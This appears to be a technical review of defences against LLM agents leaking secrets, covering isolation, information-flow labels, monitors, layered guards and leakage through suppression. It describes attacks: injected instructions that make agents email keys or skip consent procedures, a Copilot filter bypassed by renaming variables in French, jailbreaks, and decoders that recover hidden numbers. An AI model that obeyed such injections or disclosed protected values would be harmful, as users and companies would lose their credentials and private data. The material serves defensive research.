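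The coding assistant GitHub Copilot had a similar weakness. Its filter blocked suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code, and it stopped Copilot from completing a function from the video game Quake. But when researchers translated the variable names in the prompt into French, Copilot produced the function with French names. Counting close copies as well as exact ones as much as doubled the measured amount of memorised text.

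Paraphrase is less of a problem for keys than for prose, but a reader can easily restore a key written backwards or with extra spaces. A mask on the model's tokens can also miss the same characters split into different tokens, so it should check the text itself. It also has to act early, because if it forbids only the last of the payment key's 12 tokens, the other 11 are already out and an attacker can try every possible ending. Forbidding any four consecutive tokens of the key would be safer, and would rarely interfere with ordinary text because a random string seldom shares four tokens in a row with anything else. An observer might still learn something from the gap left in the output.

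Masking the key would not have stopped the attack in the PIN experiment, because the lists contained neither the PIN nor anything close to it. The attack requires a copy of the model, a good idea of the prompt and a secret short enough to search for, so it threatens PINs more than long keys.

The agent may also have to send the key to the payment provider, in which case the operator must lift the mask for that one call. To do this safely, the software has to recognise the call and check where it is going. Software that can do that could also insert the key itself, so the model would never need to write it.

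## The case for keeping secrets out of the model's context

A company could avoid much of this trouble by never showing the payment key to the model. When the agent opens `.env.production`, software replaces the key with a placeholder such as `PAYMENT_KEY`. The agent can still see that the database address is wrong. If it needs to contact the payment provider, it writes the placeholder in the request, and the tool that sends the request swaps in the real key.

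People who favour isolation argue that a model can't leak a key it never read. Training has to work in every conversation, and a monitor has to recognise the key in every form the model might give it. With isolation, the model has no key to encode, reword or reveal under pressure, whether in its answer, its reasoning or a message to another agent. The method works with rented models because it needs neither weights nor token probabilities, and for a known key it adds almost no computation. The agent can also still use the key, which it can't do if a filter blocks the key everywhere. Supporters conclude that effort spent on training, decoding controls and monitors would do more good if it went into system architecture.

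### Using a value without revealing it

In *TRAP*, Moon, Nam and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use a private value for a task and still refuse to disclose it. They made 500 documents of ten types, including passports, payslips, contracts and account settings, presented as text, images or both. Each document comes with two requests, which the model receives in separate runs. The task query asks it to call a tool using private values, for example to verify someone's identity from a date of birth. The attack query asks for one of those values, as in "What is the passport number?" A program checks the tool call and searches the model's answer for the value.

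Of the 22 models, 15 completed more than 60% of the tasks, and every one of those protected the value in less than 27% of cases. Some of the results were:

| Model | Tasks completed | Values protected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 76.6% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | 72.2% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.2% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 58.6% | 30.8% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 33.6% | 38.4% |

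These results are weak evidence that models can't keep secrets, because the base prompt explained how to call tools but gave no privacy instruction. A user who gives an assistant a passport and asks for its number usually wants the number. Some of the higher scores also reflect failures to read the values. Models tended to protect more values in images than in text, which Moon and colleagues attribute to extraction errors.

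The researchers then tried four prompts that did mention privacy or discretion. One allowed the model to use private information for its task but told it never to share any when asked. Stronger instructions protected more values, but the models completed fewer tasks. An automatic search for a better prompt showed the same trade-off, although it had only 18 training examples.

A better reason to take the decision away from the model is that it can't check who is typing, whereas ordinary software can check a login. It may be proper to tell a finance director the company's revenue, but the model can't confirm that the user is the finance director. In another experiment, using corporate documents, Moon and colleagues added a sentence stating whether the user had permission to see the document. When the sentence stated that the user did, the share of values Claude Sonnet 4.5 protected was 26.4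 percentage points lower, and its task completion rate was 30 points higher. They write that task accuracy hardly changed for any model, which is clearly wrong for this one.

Moon and colleagues went on to test isolation by replacing each private value with a labelled key that only the tool layer could resolve. They compared three versions:

- *Oracle* knew which fields were private and had the source files behind the images, so it could cover the values precisely.
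- *Practical* knew which fields were private but had to find them in the finished image with text-recognition software.
- *Auto* also had to work out which fields were private, using an LLM.

With Oracle, every model tested protected at least 90% of the values and completed about as many tasks as before. Practical and Auto did worse on both measures, because they left some private text visible and covered some text that the model needed.

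Even Oracle fell short of 100%. Moon and colleagues explain that some masks left fragments showing, some labels were too small to read, and a model could sometimes infer a value from other fields. They say an age and a birth month may reveal a full date of birth, but the day would still be missing. Lucky guesses may also have contributed, since some private fields, such as blood type and performance rating, have few possible values. Most of these problems don't arise with a known API key in a text file, because software can find the exact string and replace it.

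### Does softmax make leaks inevitable?

Moon and colleagues also offer a theorem to show that prompts and training can never be enough. Suppose that at each of $N$ steps in an attack, the chance of triggering a leak is at least $\epsilon$, whatever happened at earlier steps. The risk then builds up as it does along a chain of agents:

$$P_{\text{leak}} \geq 1 - (1-\epsilon)^N \geq 1 - e^{-\epsilon N}$$

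This approaches certainty as the attack gets longer. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so they conclude that a soft constraint can lower $\epsilon$ but not to zero.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion requires $\epsilon$ to be a fixed floor, not just a chance above zero at each step. If the chance starts at one in a thousand and halves every time, the total risk never exceeds 0.2%, however long the attack lasts. Real models may well have a floor, since their logits can't grow without limit, but the proof doesn't show how high it is. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, an attack of 10,000 steps would almost certainly succeed. With $\epsilon = 10^{-9}$, the bound for the same attack is only one in 100,000, and it doesn't reach 50% until about 700 million steps.

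Many samplers also cut off unlikely tokens after softmax. *Top-k* keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens, and *top-p* keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to, say, 0.95. Both set the probability of every other token to exactly zero. Moon and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, wherever a model supported it. Their theorem therefore can't explain their benchmark results. The models disclosed the passport number because that was the most likely answer, and a sampler that removes unlikely tokens would not have stopped them.

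The theorem's second assumption is that a model able to complete the task must have some point at which an attack can trigger a leak. This assumption is much of what the theorem was supposed to prove.

Isolation doesn't reduce the risk of a leak to zero either, because softmax gives every token some probability. A model that has never read the payment key could in principle still write it by accident. The chance is negligible for a random 128-bit key, but one in 10,000 for a four-digit PIN. The better argument for isolation is that it reduces the risk to that of a guess, which a company can calculate without knowing anything about the model.

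### Labels that travel with the data

The attacks in TRAP consist only of questions. An attacker could instead persuade the agent to email `PAYMENT_KEY` to an outside address. If the email tool resolves placeholders, it will send the real key, even though the key was never in the model's context. A tool might also include the key in an error message, which would put it into the context. Isolation therefore needs rules about which tools may resolve a placeholder, and for which recipients.

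*Information flow control*, an approach that dates from the 1970s, supplies such rules. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES. In outline, it works like this:

1. Software attaches a label to each piece of data, listing who may read it. The payment key's label might list the operations team and the payment provider.

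2. The labels follow the data. If the agent combines $x$ and $y$, only people who may read both may read the result:

$$S_{xy} = S_x \cap S_y$$

If the operations team and the support staff may read a ticket, only the operations team may read text based on both the ticket and the key.

3. Before each tool call, software compares the label $S$ of the outgoing data with the set $R$ of people who will receive it. The call goes ahead only if $R \subseteq S$.

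A second label records whether the data comes from a trusted source. This lets the system refuse a bank transfer, for example, if text from a stranger's email may have influenced the decision to make it.

The second step is difficult with LLMs because it is hard to tell which parts of the context influenced a sentence. The safe rule is to give the sentence the combined label of the entire context. Under this rule, an agent that has read the payment key can't even post "fixed the database address" in a public ticket. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) also warns that an agent's context label can quickly become too restrictive.

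Costa and colleagues measured how much this approach reduces task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. The table shows the share of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
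| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES limits the spread of labels by hiding data. If a tool result would tighten the context's label, the software stores it in a variable and gives the main model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool, or to a second, "quarantined" LLM that has no tools. (Willison proposed this two-LLM arrangement in 2023.) The quarantined LLM might summarise an email, for example, and the software stores the summary in another labelled variable. If the main model needs a fact about the hidden data, the quarantined LLM can return a yes or no, and a policy can permit that small disclosure.

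With label checks, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent, averaged across the four settings. The gap was 16 points with the reasoning model o1, which used the variables more skilfully. Newer models would probably do even better. But with GPT-4o, FIDES completed only about half the tasks, while the ordinary agent without checks completed 84%.

No prompt injection succeeded against FIDES with its checks on, whereas 152 succeeded against the ordinary agent without them. However, Costa and colleagues had labelled as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks use. This is good evidence that FIDES enforces its labels, but not that a company would choose the right ones. In these tests, FIDES also hid data only because it was untrusted, not because it was confidential, so the completion rates may not apply to an agent that hides secrets.

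*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains the spread differently. Before each step, a screener selects the parts of the conversation that the step needs. The screener is either an LLM or a small network trained on attention scores, which estimate how much each part of the input affects the output. Software then blanks out anything with a stricter label than the selected parts, and the new output takes only the labels of those parts. If a tool call would still break the rules, the system asks the user. A screener mistake can spoil the task or cause a needless question, but it can't leak hidden data, because the model never sees what the software blanked out.

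The evaluation used 37 shopping, payment and flight-booking tasks. Hiding all private data left only 35% of them achievable. With the LLM screener, the agent completed 40% even if the user refused every request for permission, and it could complete more if the user agreed. The screener asked unnecessarily in 8.1% of cases, compared with 29.7% for a system that asks before every tool call. (The paper's definitions of false positives and false negatives are swapped, so the descriptions of these two rates follow how the paper uses them.) On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the LLM screener more than doubled the cost and running time.

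### A checkpoint the attacker can't talk to

Labels can also help when the model has to read the secret. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model shouldn't decide whether its own disclosures are proper, because an attacker who controls the conversation can influence the decision.

One attack targeted an agent whose prompt set out a strict procedure for information requests: check who is asking, ask the data's owner for consent, and wait for a reply. The attacker shared a document and invited the agent to fill in its section, without requesting any information. The agent treated this as ordinary teamwork, never started the procedure, and leaked 52.2% of the sensitive items. In a second attack, an email asked for a one-word reply while a shared page told the agent to write out the details on that page. A third attack got the agent to delete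 the false records, which revealed which ones were genuine.

The FlowSeal defence begins with a register of sensitive records, each with its owner and permitted recipients. Code outside the model intercepts every tool call that writes or shares something. It lets messages to trusted recipients through and blocks those to recipients on a blacklist. For anyone else, a separate LLM receives the protected records and the proposed text, and labels the text "safe" or "blocked". This LLM doesn't receive the conversation in which the attacker made the request sound reasonable.

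| Attack | Items leaked with the prompt procedure | Items leaked with FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in a shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Cleaning up a list of records | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Splitting the request across two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% achieved by the most useful prompt-based defence, but none of those tasks required sensitive information. In a separate test, where sharing was appropriate and the owner would agree if asked, the FlowSeal agent shared only 32.7% of the items. Agents with four other defences shared between 61.0% and 85.6%. Shim and colleagues attribute the low rate to the FlowSeal agent asking for consent less often. This would be a serious problem for a company that wants its agents to pass on records when they should.

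FlowSeal also depends heavily on an LLM checker's judgement. With the checker set to approve everything, the shared-document attack leaked 24.9% of items, and with it set to block everything, the agent completed no tasks. The proof of confidentiality explicitly excludes cases in which the checker wrongly answers "safe". Tracking what the agent has read seems to add little, because FlowSeal treats every registered record as read from the start. In practice it is a compulsory output filter with access to the secrets, which is still a large improvement on asking the agent to police itself.

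Shim and colleagues leave prompt injection to other defences. FIDES checks labels in ordinary code, but they dismiss it by wrongly claiming that its LLM enforces the policy. They didn't test FIDES against their attacks.

### What a proof about a monitor can establish

Several of these systems have formal guarantees, but it isn't obvious what an agent should guarantee. If private data were never allowed to affect what outsiders see, an assistant couldn't tell people when its user is free. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proposes comparing the agent with an ideal version of itself.

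These agents follow a plan that a trusted planner fixes before they read anything untrusted. A monitor allows or denies each tool call. The model may obey instructions hidden in what it reads and make extra calls. The reference agent has the same plan and monitor, but its model never obeys such instructions.

Let $\text{leak}_X(s_1, s_2)$ mean that, for some input from the attacker, agent $X$ behaves visibly differently when the secret is $s_1$ than when it is $s_2$. The real agent $O$ is *relatively secure* with respect to the reference $V$ if, for every pair of secrets,

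$$\text{leak}_O(s_1, s_2) \Rightarrow \text{leak}_V(s_1, s_2)$$

Suppose an assistant has permission to send its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. If it follows an injected instruction to send the calendar, it still passes, because a genuine meeting request would have revealed the same information. If the assistant also holds a password-reset code and follows an injected instruction to send it, it fails, because no email would make the reference agent reveal the code.

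Dongol proves that such an agent and its monitor are secure together if each meets its own conditions. The agent must follow its plan except for injected requests, which can begin only after it has read untrusted content. From then until the model starts a fresh session, the monitor must silently deny every request an injection could make. The proofs for the agent and the monitor are separate, so a single proof about the monitor covers every plan.

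The simplest such monitor is a *fence*, which permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use as soon as the agent reads untrusted content. The payment agent would lose the ability to make web requests when it opened a bug report from the public. If the tools were withdrawn only after the agent had also read the key, an injected call could send the key first. A fence can stop the agent from doing its job. The theorem doesn't measure that, so even a monitor that denies everything is relatively secure.

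The proof checker Isabelle/HOL verified the theory and 25 small test cases. One case shows that approving a tool is riskier than approving an exact message, since an injection can use the approval to send something else. In another, an agent labels data but not the decisions based on it. The agent sends an outsider 1 or 0, depending on an answer that an injection has tied to a secret. Both numbers are public and pass the label check, but the choice between them reveals something about the secret. Costa and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in FIDES, which tracks data that the agent copies but not what an observer could learn from the order of its tool calls.

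The fence theorem assumes that each injection is a single tool call, that when the model obeys doesn't depend on the secret, and that the attacker can't see refusals or timing. It doesn't apply to agents whose model chooses each call as it goes along, which include ReAct agents and so probably most coding assistants. It also doesn't address accidental leaks. If the plan itself posts the payment key in a public ticket, the agent still counts as relatively secure, because the reference agent does the same.

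The definition can also count a full leak as secure. Suppose the reference agent tells an attacker whether a guessed password is correct. The attacker can then tell any two passwords apart by guessing one of them, so an injection that makes the real agent send the whole password counts as secure, even though one guess would normally reveal almost nothing. Dongol gives a stricter definition that rules this out, and the fence satisfies it.

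### Where isolation runs out

Sometimes the agent has to know something about the hidden value. For example, a payment service might be failing because someone put a test key in the live settings, and an agent that sees only the placeholder `PAYMENT_KEY` can't detect the mistake. Defenders of isolation answer that ordinary code or a quarantined LLM can check the key and reply yes or no. Each reply reveals at most one bit, so a few replies do little to expose a long random key, but 14 well-chosen questions are enough to identify a four-digit PIN.

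An agent can usually use credentials such as passwords without reading them, but it may need to reason about the contents of a medical history or contract. For example, it can't judge whether two drugs interact if it sees only a placeholder for each. A quarantined LLM could make that judgement, but it would then have read the secret, and something would have to check its output. In AgentDojo, more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks required the agent to learn something from the data before it could choose its next step.

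Isolation also fails if nobody has identified the secret. In one test, FlowSeal released a health detail that was missing from its register, and TRAP's Auto version lost accuracy partly because it had to find the private fields itself. A company can label sources instead of individual values, for example by hiding every password field in every settings file. Searching what the agent reads is also easier than searching what it writes, since a password in a file is still in its original form. These methods work well for settings files, but not for a password that a customer has pasted into the middle of an email.

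Finally, placeholders don't protect secrets that the model memorised during training. Advocates of keeping secrets out of the context answer that they should also be kept out of the training data. If a model has already memorised a key, the company can cancel it and issue a new one, but it can't do the same with a patient's diagnosis.

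## Do several layers stop more leaks than one?

Every approach so far lets some leaks through, so the natural suggestion is to combine several. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) states that "No single-layer defense is sufficient", and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes layers as complementary because each addresses a different kind of failure. The argument is partly arithmetical, but people rarely do the calculation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that everyone recommends layers and "nobody says what a layer is worth". A few recent experiments have begun to measure the value of layers, mostly with attacks and dangerous commands, not leaked secrets.

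### How miss rates combine

Suppose privacy training fails to prevent 30% of leaks, a monitor misses 20%, and a final check on outgoing messages misses 10%. If the three fail independently, the share of leaks that gets past all of them is $0.3 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.006$, or 0.6%.

Independence here means that a leak that escapes the first layer is no harder for the second to catch than any other leak. That assumption may well be false. If 5% of leaks look harmless and all three layers miss them, at least 5% will get through, however well the layers catch the rest. If each layer's overall miss rate stays the same and failures are independent on the other 95% of leaks, the combined miss rate is 5.2%, almost nine times the first estimate.

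The general formula replaces each miss rate after the first with a conditional one. If $M_i$ means that layer $i$ misses the leak, then

$$P(\text{all miss}) = P(M_1)\, P(M_2 \mid M_1)\, P(M_3 \mid M_1, M_2)$$

For two layers with miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the same quantity using the correlation $\rho$ between their failures:

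$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2$$

Here $s_i = \sqrt{p_i - p_i^2}$ is the standard deviation of layer $i$'s results, counting a miss as 1 and a catch as 0.

If two layers miss 20% and 10% of leaks, together they miss 2% when $\rho = 0$ and 6.8% when $\rho = 0.4$. At the highest correlation these rates allow, 0.67, they miss 10%, so the weaker layer adds nothing. At any lower correlation the weaker layer still helps, as long as it doesn't interfere with the stronger one.

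### How false alarms combine

False alarms accumulate as layers are added. Suppose each of three layers wrongly stops 0.1% of harmless steps, and a session has 100 steps. That makes 300 opportunities for a false alarm, and the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.999^{300} \approx 0.26$$

The layers would therefore interrupt about 26% of harmless sessions. Keeping that share below 5% would require each check to raise a false alarm no more than about once in 5,800 steps.

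The layers interrupt fewer sessions when their false alarms are correlated. If all three always misfired on the same steps, they would interrupt only 9.5% of sessions. *The Price of Safety* (2026), which stacks four defences for an agent's memory, accordingly treats the build-up of wrongly blocked input as something to test rather than assume.

A company could instead require two of the three layers to agree before stopping anything. If the layers err independently, this would reduce the share of interrupted sessions to about 0.03%. But with miss rates of 30%, 20% and 10%, it would also let through 9.8% of leaks, about as many as the best layer alone would miss.

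Even one layer can make an agent much less useful. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection defences, a filter called PIGuard cut the share of ordinary tasks that an agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

### Rules and judges

The best evidence on whether the layers' miss rates multiply comes from checks on what agents propose to do, such as deleting a database or pushing a credential to a public repository. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) compared a set of 174 text patterns with four LLM judges on 1,119 actions, 560 of which were dangerous enough to block. The table shows results for the patterns and the three Claude judges. Each predicted combined miss rate is the patterns' miss rate multiplied by the judge's.

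| Pair | Missed by each alone | Predicted for both | Measured for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 10.5%, 17.0% | 1.8% | 7.7% |
| Opus and Sonnet | 10.5%, 17.0% | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| Patterns and Haiku | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Patterns and Opus | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Patterns and Sonnet | 13.4%, 17.0% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

A pair of judges missed about five times as many dangerous actions as multiplying their individual miss rates would predict, while the patterns combined with a judge missed close to the predicted number. All three Claude judges together still missed 4.6%, compared with a predicted 0.2%.

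Judges from different companies did little better. When Yang added one from DeepSeek, its misses overlapped with those of the Claude and GPT judges about as much as the Claude judges' misses overlapped with each other. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) warns that models from different providers make correlated errors, which chaining the models can't fix. It calls the independence of an agent's protective layers a key unanswered question.

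A layer's own miss rate was a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. Adding patterns for cloud services reduced the patterns' miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%, but a stack of three judges had already caught all the extra cases these patterns caught.

Part of the overlap between judges arises because some dangerous actions are hard for any judge to recognise. Yang estimates that this explains 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on the measure of difficulty and the definition of a miss. The definition of a miss matters because the GPT-5.5 judge referred 47 dangerous actions for human review. Its miss rate is 1.4% if a person is available to review them, but 9.8% if nobody is.

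The good result for patterns and judges needs qualifying. Only 7 to 10 dangerous actions got past each of the three pairs in the table, and a statistical test did not establish independence. The developers had also tuned the patterns on much of the test material. The patterns missed 52.9% of 87 dangerous actions from areas they didn't target. Even an independent layer with that miss rate would stop only about half of what its partner let through. On 558 risky commands collected by another team, the patterns and a judge were only about midway between independence and complete overlap.

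False alarm rates were also far above 0.1%. The three Claude judges wrongly flagged 1.1% to 4.7% of the 379 harmless actions. Even at the lowest rate, false alarms would interrupt about 65% of 100-step sessions. Ordinary steps are probably easier to judge, since some of the harmless test actions were deliberately difficult.

### Guards at different stages

A company can also place guards at different stages so that each checks different evidence. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source system that Meta uses in its own products. One of its guards, PromptGuard 2, is a small classifier that scans incoming text for phrases typical of attacks. Another, AlignmentCheck, is an LLM that checks the agent's reasoning for departures from the user's goal.

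In an example from Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components*, a travel agent reads a review page containing a hidden instruction to send the user's chat history to an outside address. PromptGuard may detect the instruction and discard the page. If it doesn't, AlignmentCheck may still detect the attack when the agent stops planning the trip and starts summarising the chat.

Daniel Vaughan's *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026) reports that attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded 17.6% of the time with no guard, 2.9% with AlignmentCheck alone and 1.75% with AlignmentCheck and a second guard. AlignmentCheck alone stopped about 84% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports a similar result on a private dataset, where AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks with a false positive rate of 2.5%.

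Adding PromptGuard stopped about 40% of the attacks that AlignmentCheck let through. If the two guards fail independently, PromptGuard alone should also stop about 40% of successful attacks, reducing the attack success rate from 17.6% to 10.6%. A larger reduction would mean that the guards tend to miss the same attacks. Either way, the second guard improved security, but the full system reduced the share of tasks completed from 47.7% to 42.7%.

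Google DeepMind has combined training with outside defences. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that filters are brittle and don't fix the underlying problem, that the model confuses trusted instructions with untrusted data. The researchers therefore built examples of agents encountering planted instructions and fine-tuned the model to carry on with the user's task. They kept the example responses close to what the model would normally write so that it would stay useful. They also used reinforcement learning.

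Training and filters are likely to fail differently, because a trained model may ignore a malicious instruction even when a filter has not detected it. But Google used this fine-tuning in developing Gemini 2.5, so comparing that model with Gemini 2.0 would also reflect every other difference between the two. A cleaner test would use the same model with and without the fine-tuning, and run each version with and without the filter.

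An outer layer can sometimes stop attacks without any help from the model. In one combination tested in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026), the model complied with every malicious instruction, but the software around it stopped every attack. The paper concludes that the model's compliance and the agent's execution are independent events. They are separate events, but this case can't show that they are statistically independent, because measuring a correlation would require the model to refuse at least some of the time.

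### Seven layers that worked like one

Alotaibi and Ahmed built a larger stack, with seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, an old open model. They tested it on 100 harmful requests using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. With no safeguards, 74% of attempts succeeded. One safeguard, a separate model trained to recognise harmful content, reduced this to 3%. Another reduced it only to 65%, and the other five made no detectable difference. The number of layers was therefore a poor measure of the stack's protection. Results also depended heavily on the type of attack, and the best safeguard let through 19% of attempts using a second type.

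Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that a high correlation between two layers' failures may have little to do with the layers. Among pairs of layers that excluded the best safeguard, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. But repeated runs of the same attack against the unprotected model had a similar average correlation, 0.62. Some requests were easier to get answered than others, which by one estimate accounted for 71% of the association between layers.

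A leak that is hard to detect gets past a company's layers whether or not they share a design flaw, but the cause affects the remedy. If the remaining leaks are hard for every detector to catch, replacing one detector with another is unlikely to help much.

The full stack also performed worse than tests of each layer alone suggested. Wherever enough attacks succeeded to allow a comparison, more succeeded than an estimate from those tests had predicted. The same kind of estimate put the refusal rate for harmless prompts at 60%, but the full stack refused 83%. Many of these prompts resembled harmful ones, so the rate in ordinary use would presumably be lower. The results may differ from the estimates because the layers run in sequence and some change the text that later ones process, so a prompt that passes every layer separately can fail in the full stack.

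### PRISM's second layer

PRISM is one of the few defences against leaked credentials that researchers have tested with a second layer. After the monitor has finished, an audit looks for pieces of known secrets in the output:

1. When the company registers a secret, software cuts it into every possible run of eight characters. The password `blue-otter-42` has 13 characters and gives six overlapping pieces, starting with `blue-ott` and `lue-otte`.
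2. It puts each piece through SHA-256, a hash function that turns text into a fixed-length code, and stores only the codes.
3. It cuts the agent's output into eight-character pieces, hashes them in the same way and looks for matches.

The audit can catch part of a secret as well as the whole, and because it stores hashes, the company doesn't have to keep another readable copy of its passwords. However, eight characters are few enough that someone who stole the hashes could try every combination of letters and digits, so a hash that also depends on a secret key would be safer. The audit can't protect secrets shorter than eight characters, but 94% of those in the benchmark were longer. It takes less than 0.1 milliseconds per task.

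On the 2,000-task benchmark, the audit added no detections. Tapwal and colleagues keep it as a fallback for cases where each token looks safe but the tokens together spell out a secret.

This result is almost no evidence of whether the audit is redundant. The benchmark counts only complete secrets in the final output, and none remained after the monitor had run, so any second layer would have scored zero, however many leaks it could catch. The order also matters. If the audit had run alone, it should have caught nearly every leak the benchmark counts, because those leaks are exact copies and nearly all the secrets are long enough for it to detect. The monitor might then have seemed redundant instead.

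A more informative test would be to make the monitor less sensitive until it missed some leaks, then count how many of those the audit caught. This setup might also suit a company better, because the monitor seems to interfere with many harmless outputs. The audit would rarely do so, since an eight-character piece of a random key is unlikely to match other text by chance. If the audit caught the exact copies, the monitor would mainly need to catch secrets that nobody had registered or that the model had disguised. For example, the audit would miss a key with a space after every fourth character, unless it removed spaces first.

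PRISM's test of its two groups of features is also inconclusive. Based on the monitor's miss rates with each group switched off, the text features and the probability features would both miss, on average, about 0.15 of 19 leaks if they failed independently, and one if their failures overlapped completely. The full monitor missed none, but 19 leaks are too few to distinguish these possibilities.

### Which layers should fail together

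Two layers may miss the same leaks if they read the same input or learned from the same examples. Two LLMs that read the same message are therefore a poor pair. Shim and colleagues' shared-document attack worked because the disclosure looked like ordinary teamwork, and a second model reading the same conversation could easily make the same mistake. Raghav's probe of a model's activations and a simple word counter read different things, but they performed almost equally well after training on the same conversations, so using both might add little.

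Isolation and a monitor look like a much better pair. A monitor that tracks the model's probabilities might still detect the model copying a secret that isolation missed or that the model had memorised. Suppose isolation prevents 95% of leaks and the monitor catches 80%. If they fail independently, 1% of leaks get through.

But isolation and the monitor could still share a weakness. If both recognise secrets by their format, both could miss a password made of ordinary words in the middle of an email. If the monitor caught only 20% of the leaks that got past isolation, the combined miss rate would be 4%. Similarly, isolation based on a register of secrets, PRISM's audit and FlowSeal's output check all depend on someone having listed the secret, so all three could miss one that was left out, even though they act at different points.

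Privacy training should combine well with ordinary code that checks recipients. The model may misjudge an unusual situation or comply with a persuasive request, but neither mistake changes the code's list of permitted recipients. If the list is wrong, the code fails, but the trained model might still refuse to send a customer's diagnosis. This resembles Yang's pairing of patterns with a judge, although nobody in these experiments tested the combination on leaks.

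These estimates are more reliable for accidental leaks than for attacks, because attackers who adapt to a defence succeed more often than fixed tests suggest, as *AutoDojo* found with PIGuard.

Researchers would need to count the leaks each layer misses alone and the leaks all of them miss together, on the same tasks, to settle whether several layers stop more leaks than one. Tapwal and colleagues leave combining PRISM with training and decoding controls to future work, and none of the other experiments in this report tried it. With the miss rates of 30%, 20% and 10% from the first example, about 3 of 500 leaks would get past all three layers if their misses were independent. About 26 would get through if every layer missed the same 5% of leaks and the remaining misses were independent. If about 50 got through, the two weaker layers would be stopping nothing that the best one missed.

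## Can one layer weaken another?

Multiplying miss rates assumes that each layer works as well in a stack as it does alone. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It reports that a model can correctly refuse to state a secret while the secret still influences the harmless text it writes. Firmer instructions to protect the secret sometimes made it easier to recover from that text, and a filter that searches the text for the secret would find nothing.

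The researchers gave eight commercial models a random number and told them to keep it private. All eight refused every direct request for it. The researchers then made harmless, unrelated requests and trained small language models, called decoders, to guess the number from the replies. This attack uses only text, whereas the PIN experiment described earlier required a copy of the model.

The decoders guessed two-digit numbers correctly every time for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, they succeeded 82% and 44% of the time, respectively. With eight digits, the best result was 41% of individual digits guessed correctly, compared with 10% by chance. The decoders extracted no information from GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast at four digits or more. These are the best results from many kinds of request and several decoders, so a typical attempt would do worse.

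Removing numbers from the output doesn't stop a numeric secret from leaking. In a test with 178 real user requests and a one-digit secret, researchers deleted every digit from the replies, but a decoder still identified Claude Opus 4.6's secret in 61% of 80 cases. For GPT-5.4, the best clue to the secret was the length of the reply.

Personal facts also left traces that a trained classifier could sometimes detect. In a test with 15 facts from one user's profile, an LLM judge that looked for explicit mentions detected 8.2% of the facts in Claude Opus 4.6's context, with a false positive rate of 2.4%. At the same false positive rate, the classifier detected 14.0%. The gain is modest, but it came from leaks that a text-checking layer would miss.

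### Leaking a value by avoiding it

Fairoze and colleagues propose that the numbers leak through suppression, a model's systematic avoidance of a value it must protect. They measure it as

$$S = 1 - \frac{P(\text{secret})}{P_{\text{uniform}}}$$

Here $P(\text{secret})$ is the protected value's share of the $N$-digit numbers that the model writes, and $P_{\text{uniform}} = 10^{-N}$ is its share if every number were equally likely. For a two-digit secret, $P_{\text{uniform}}$ is 1 in 100. If the secret makes up 1 in 400 of the two-digit numbers the model writes, $S$ is 0.75, and if the model never writes it, $S$ is 1.

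Across the eight models, the rank correlation between suppression and leakage was 0.95. Most of that comes from the gap between models that leak and models that don't. Among the three leaky models in this comparison, the correlation was only 0.50, because Claude Opus 4.6 suppressed less than GPT-5.4 but leaked more. Three models are too few to show whether suppression and leakage are related within that group.

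In another test, the researchers put several numbers in the context and told the model to protect one. The decoder found Claude Opus 4.6's protected two-digit number 38% of the time and returned any given other number less than 1% of the time, about as often as chance. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because the decoder had apparently learned to find only protected numbers. The model's own behaviour is better evidence. It wrote the protected number between 2 and 11 times less often than the others, depending on the set-up.

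The wording of the instruction also mattered. The table shows the share of digits recovered from two-digit secrets, where chance is 0.1.

| Model | One-line instruction | Standard instruction | Long formal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.054 | 0.433 | 0.643 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.170 | 0.420 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.695 | 0.703 | 0.683 |

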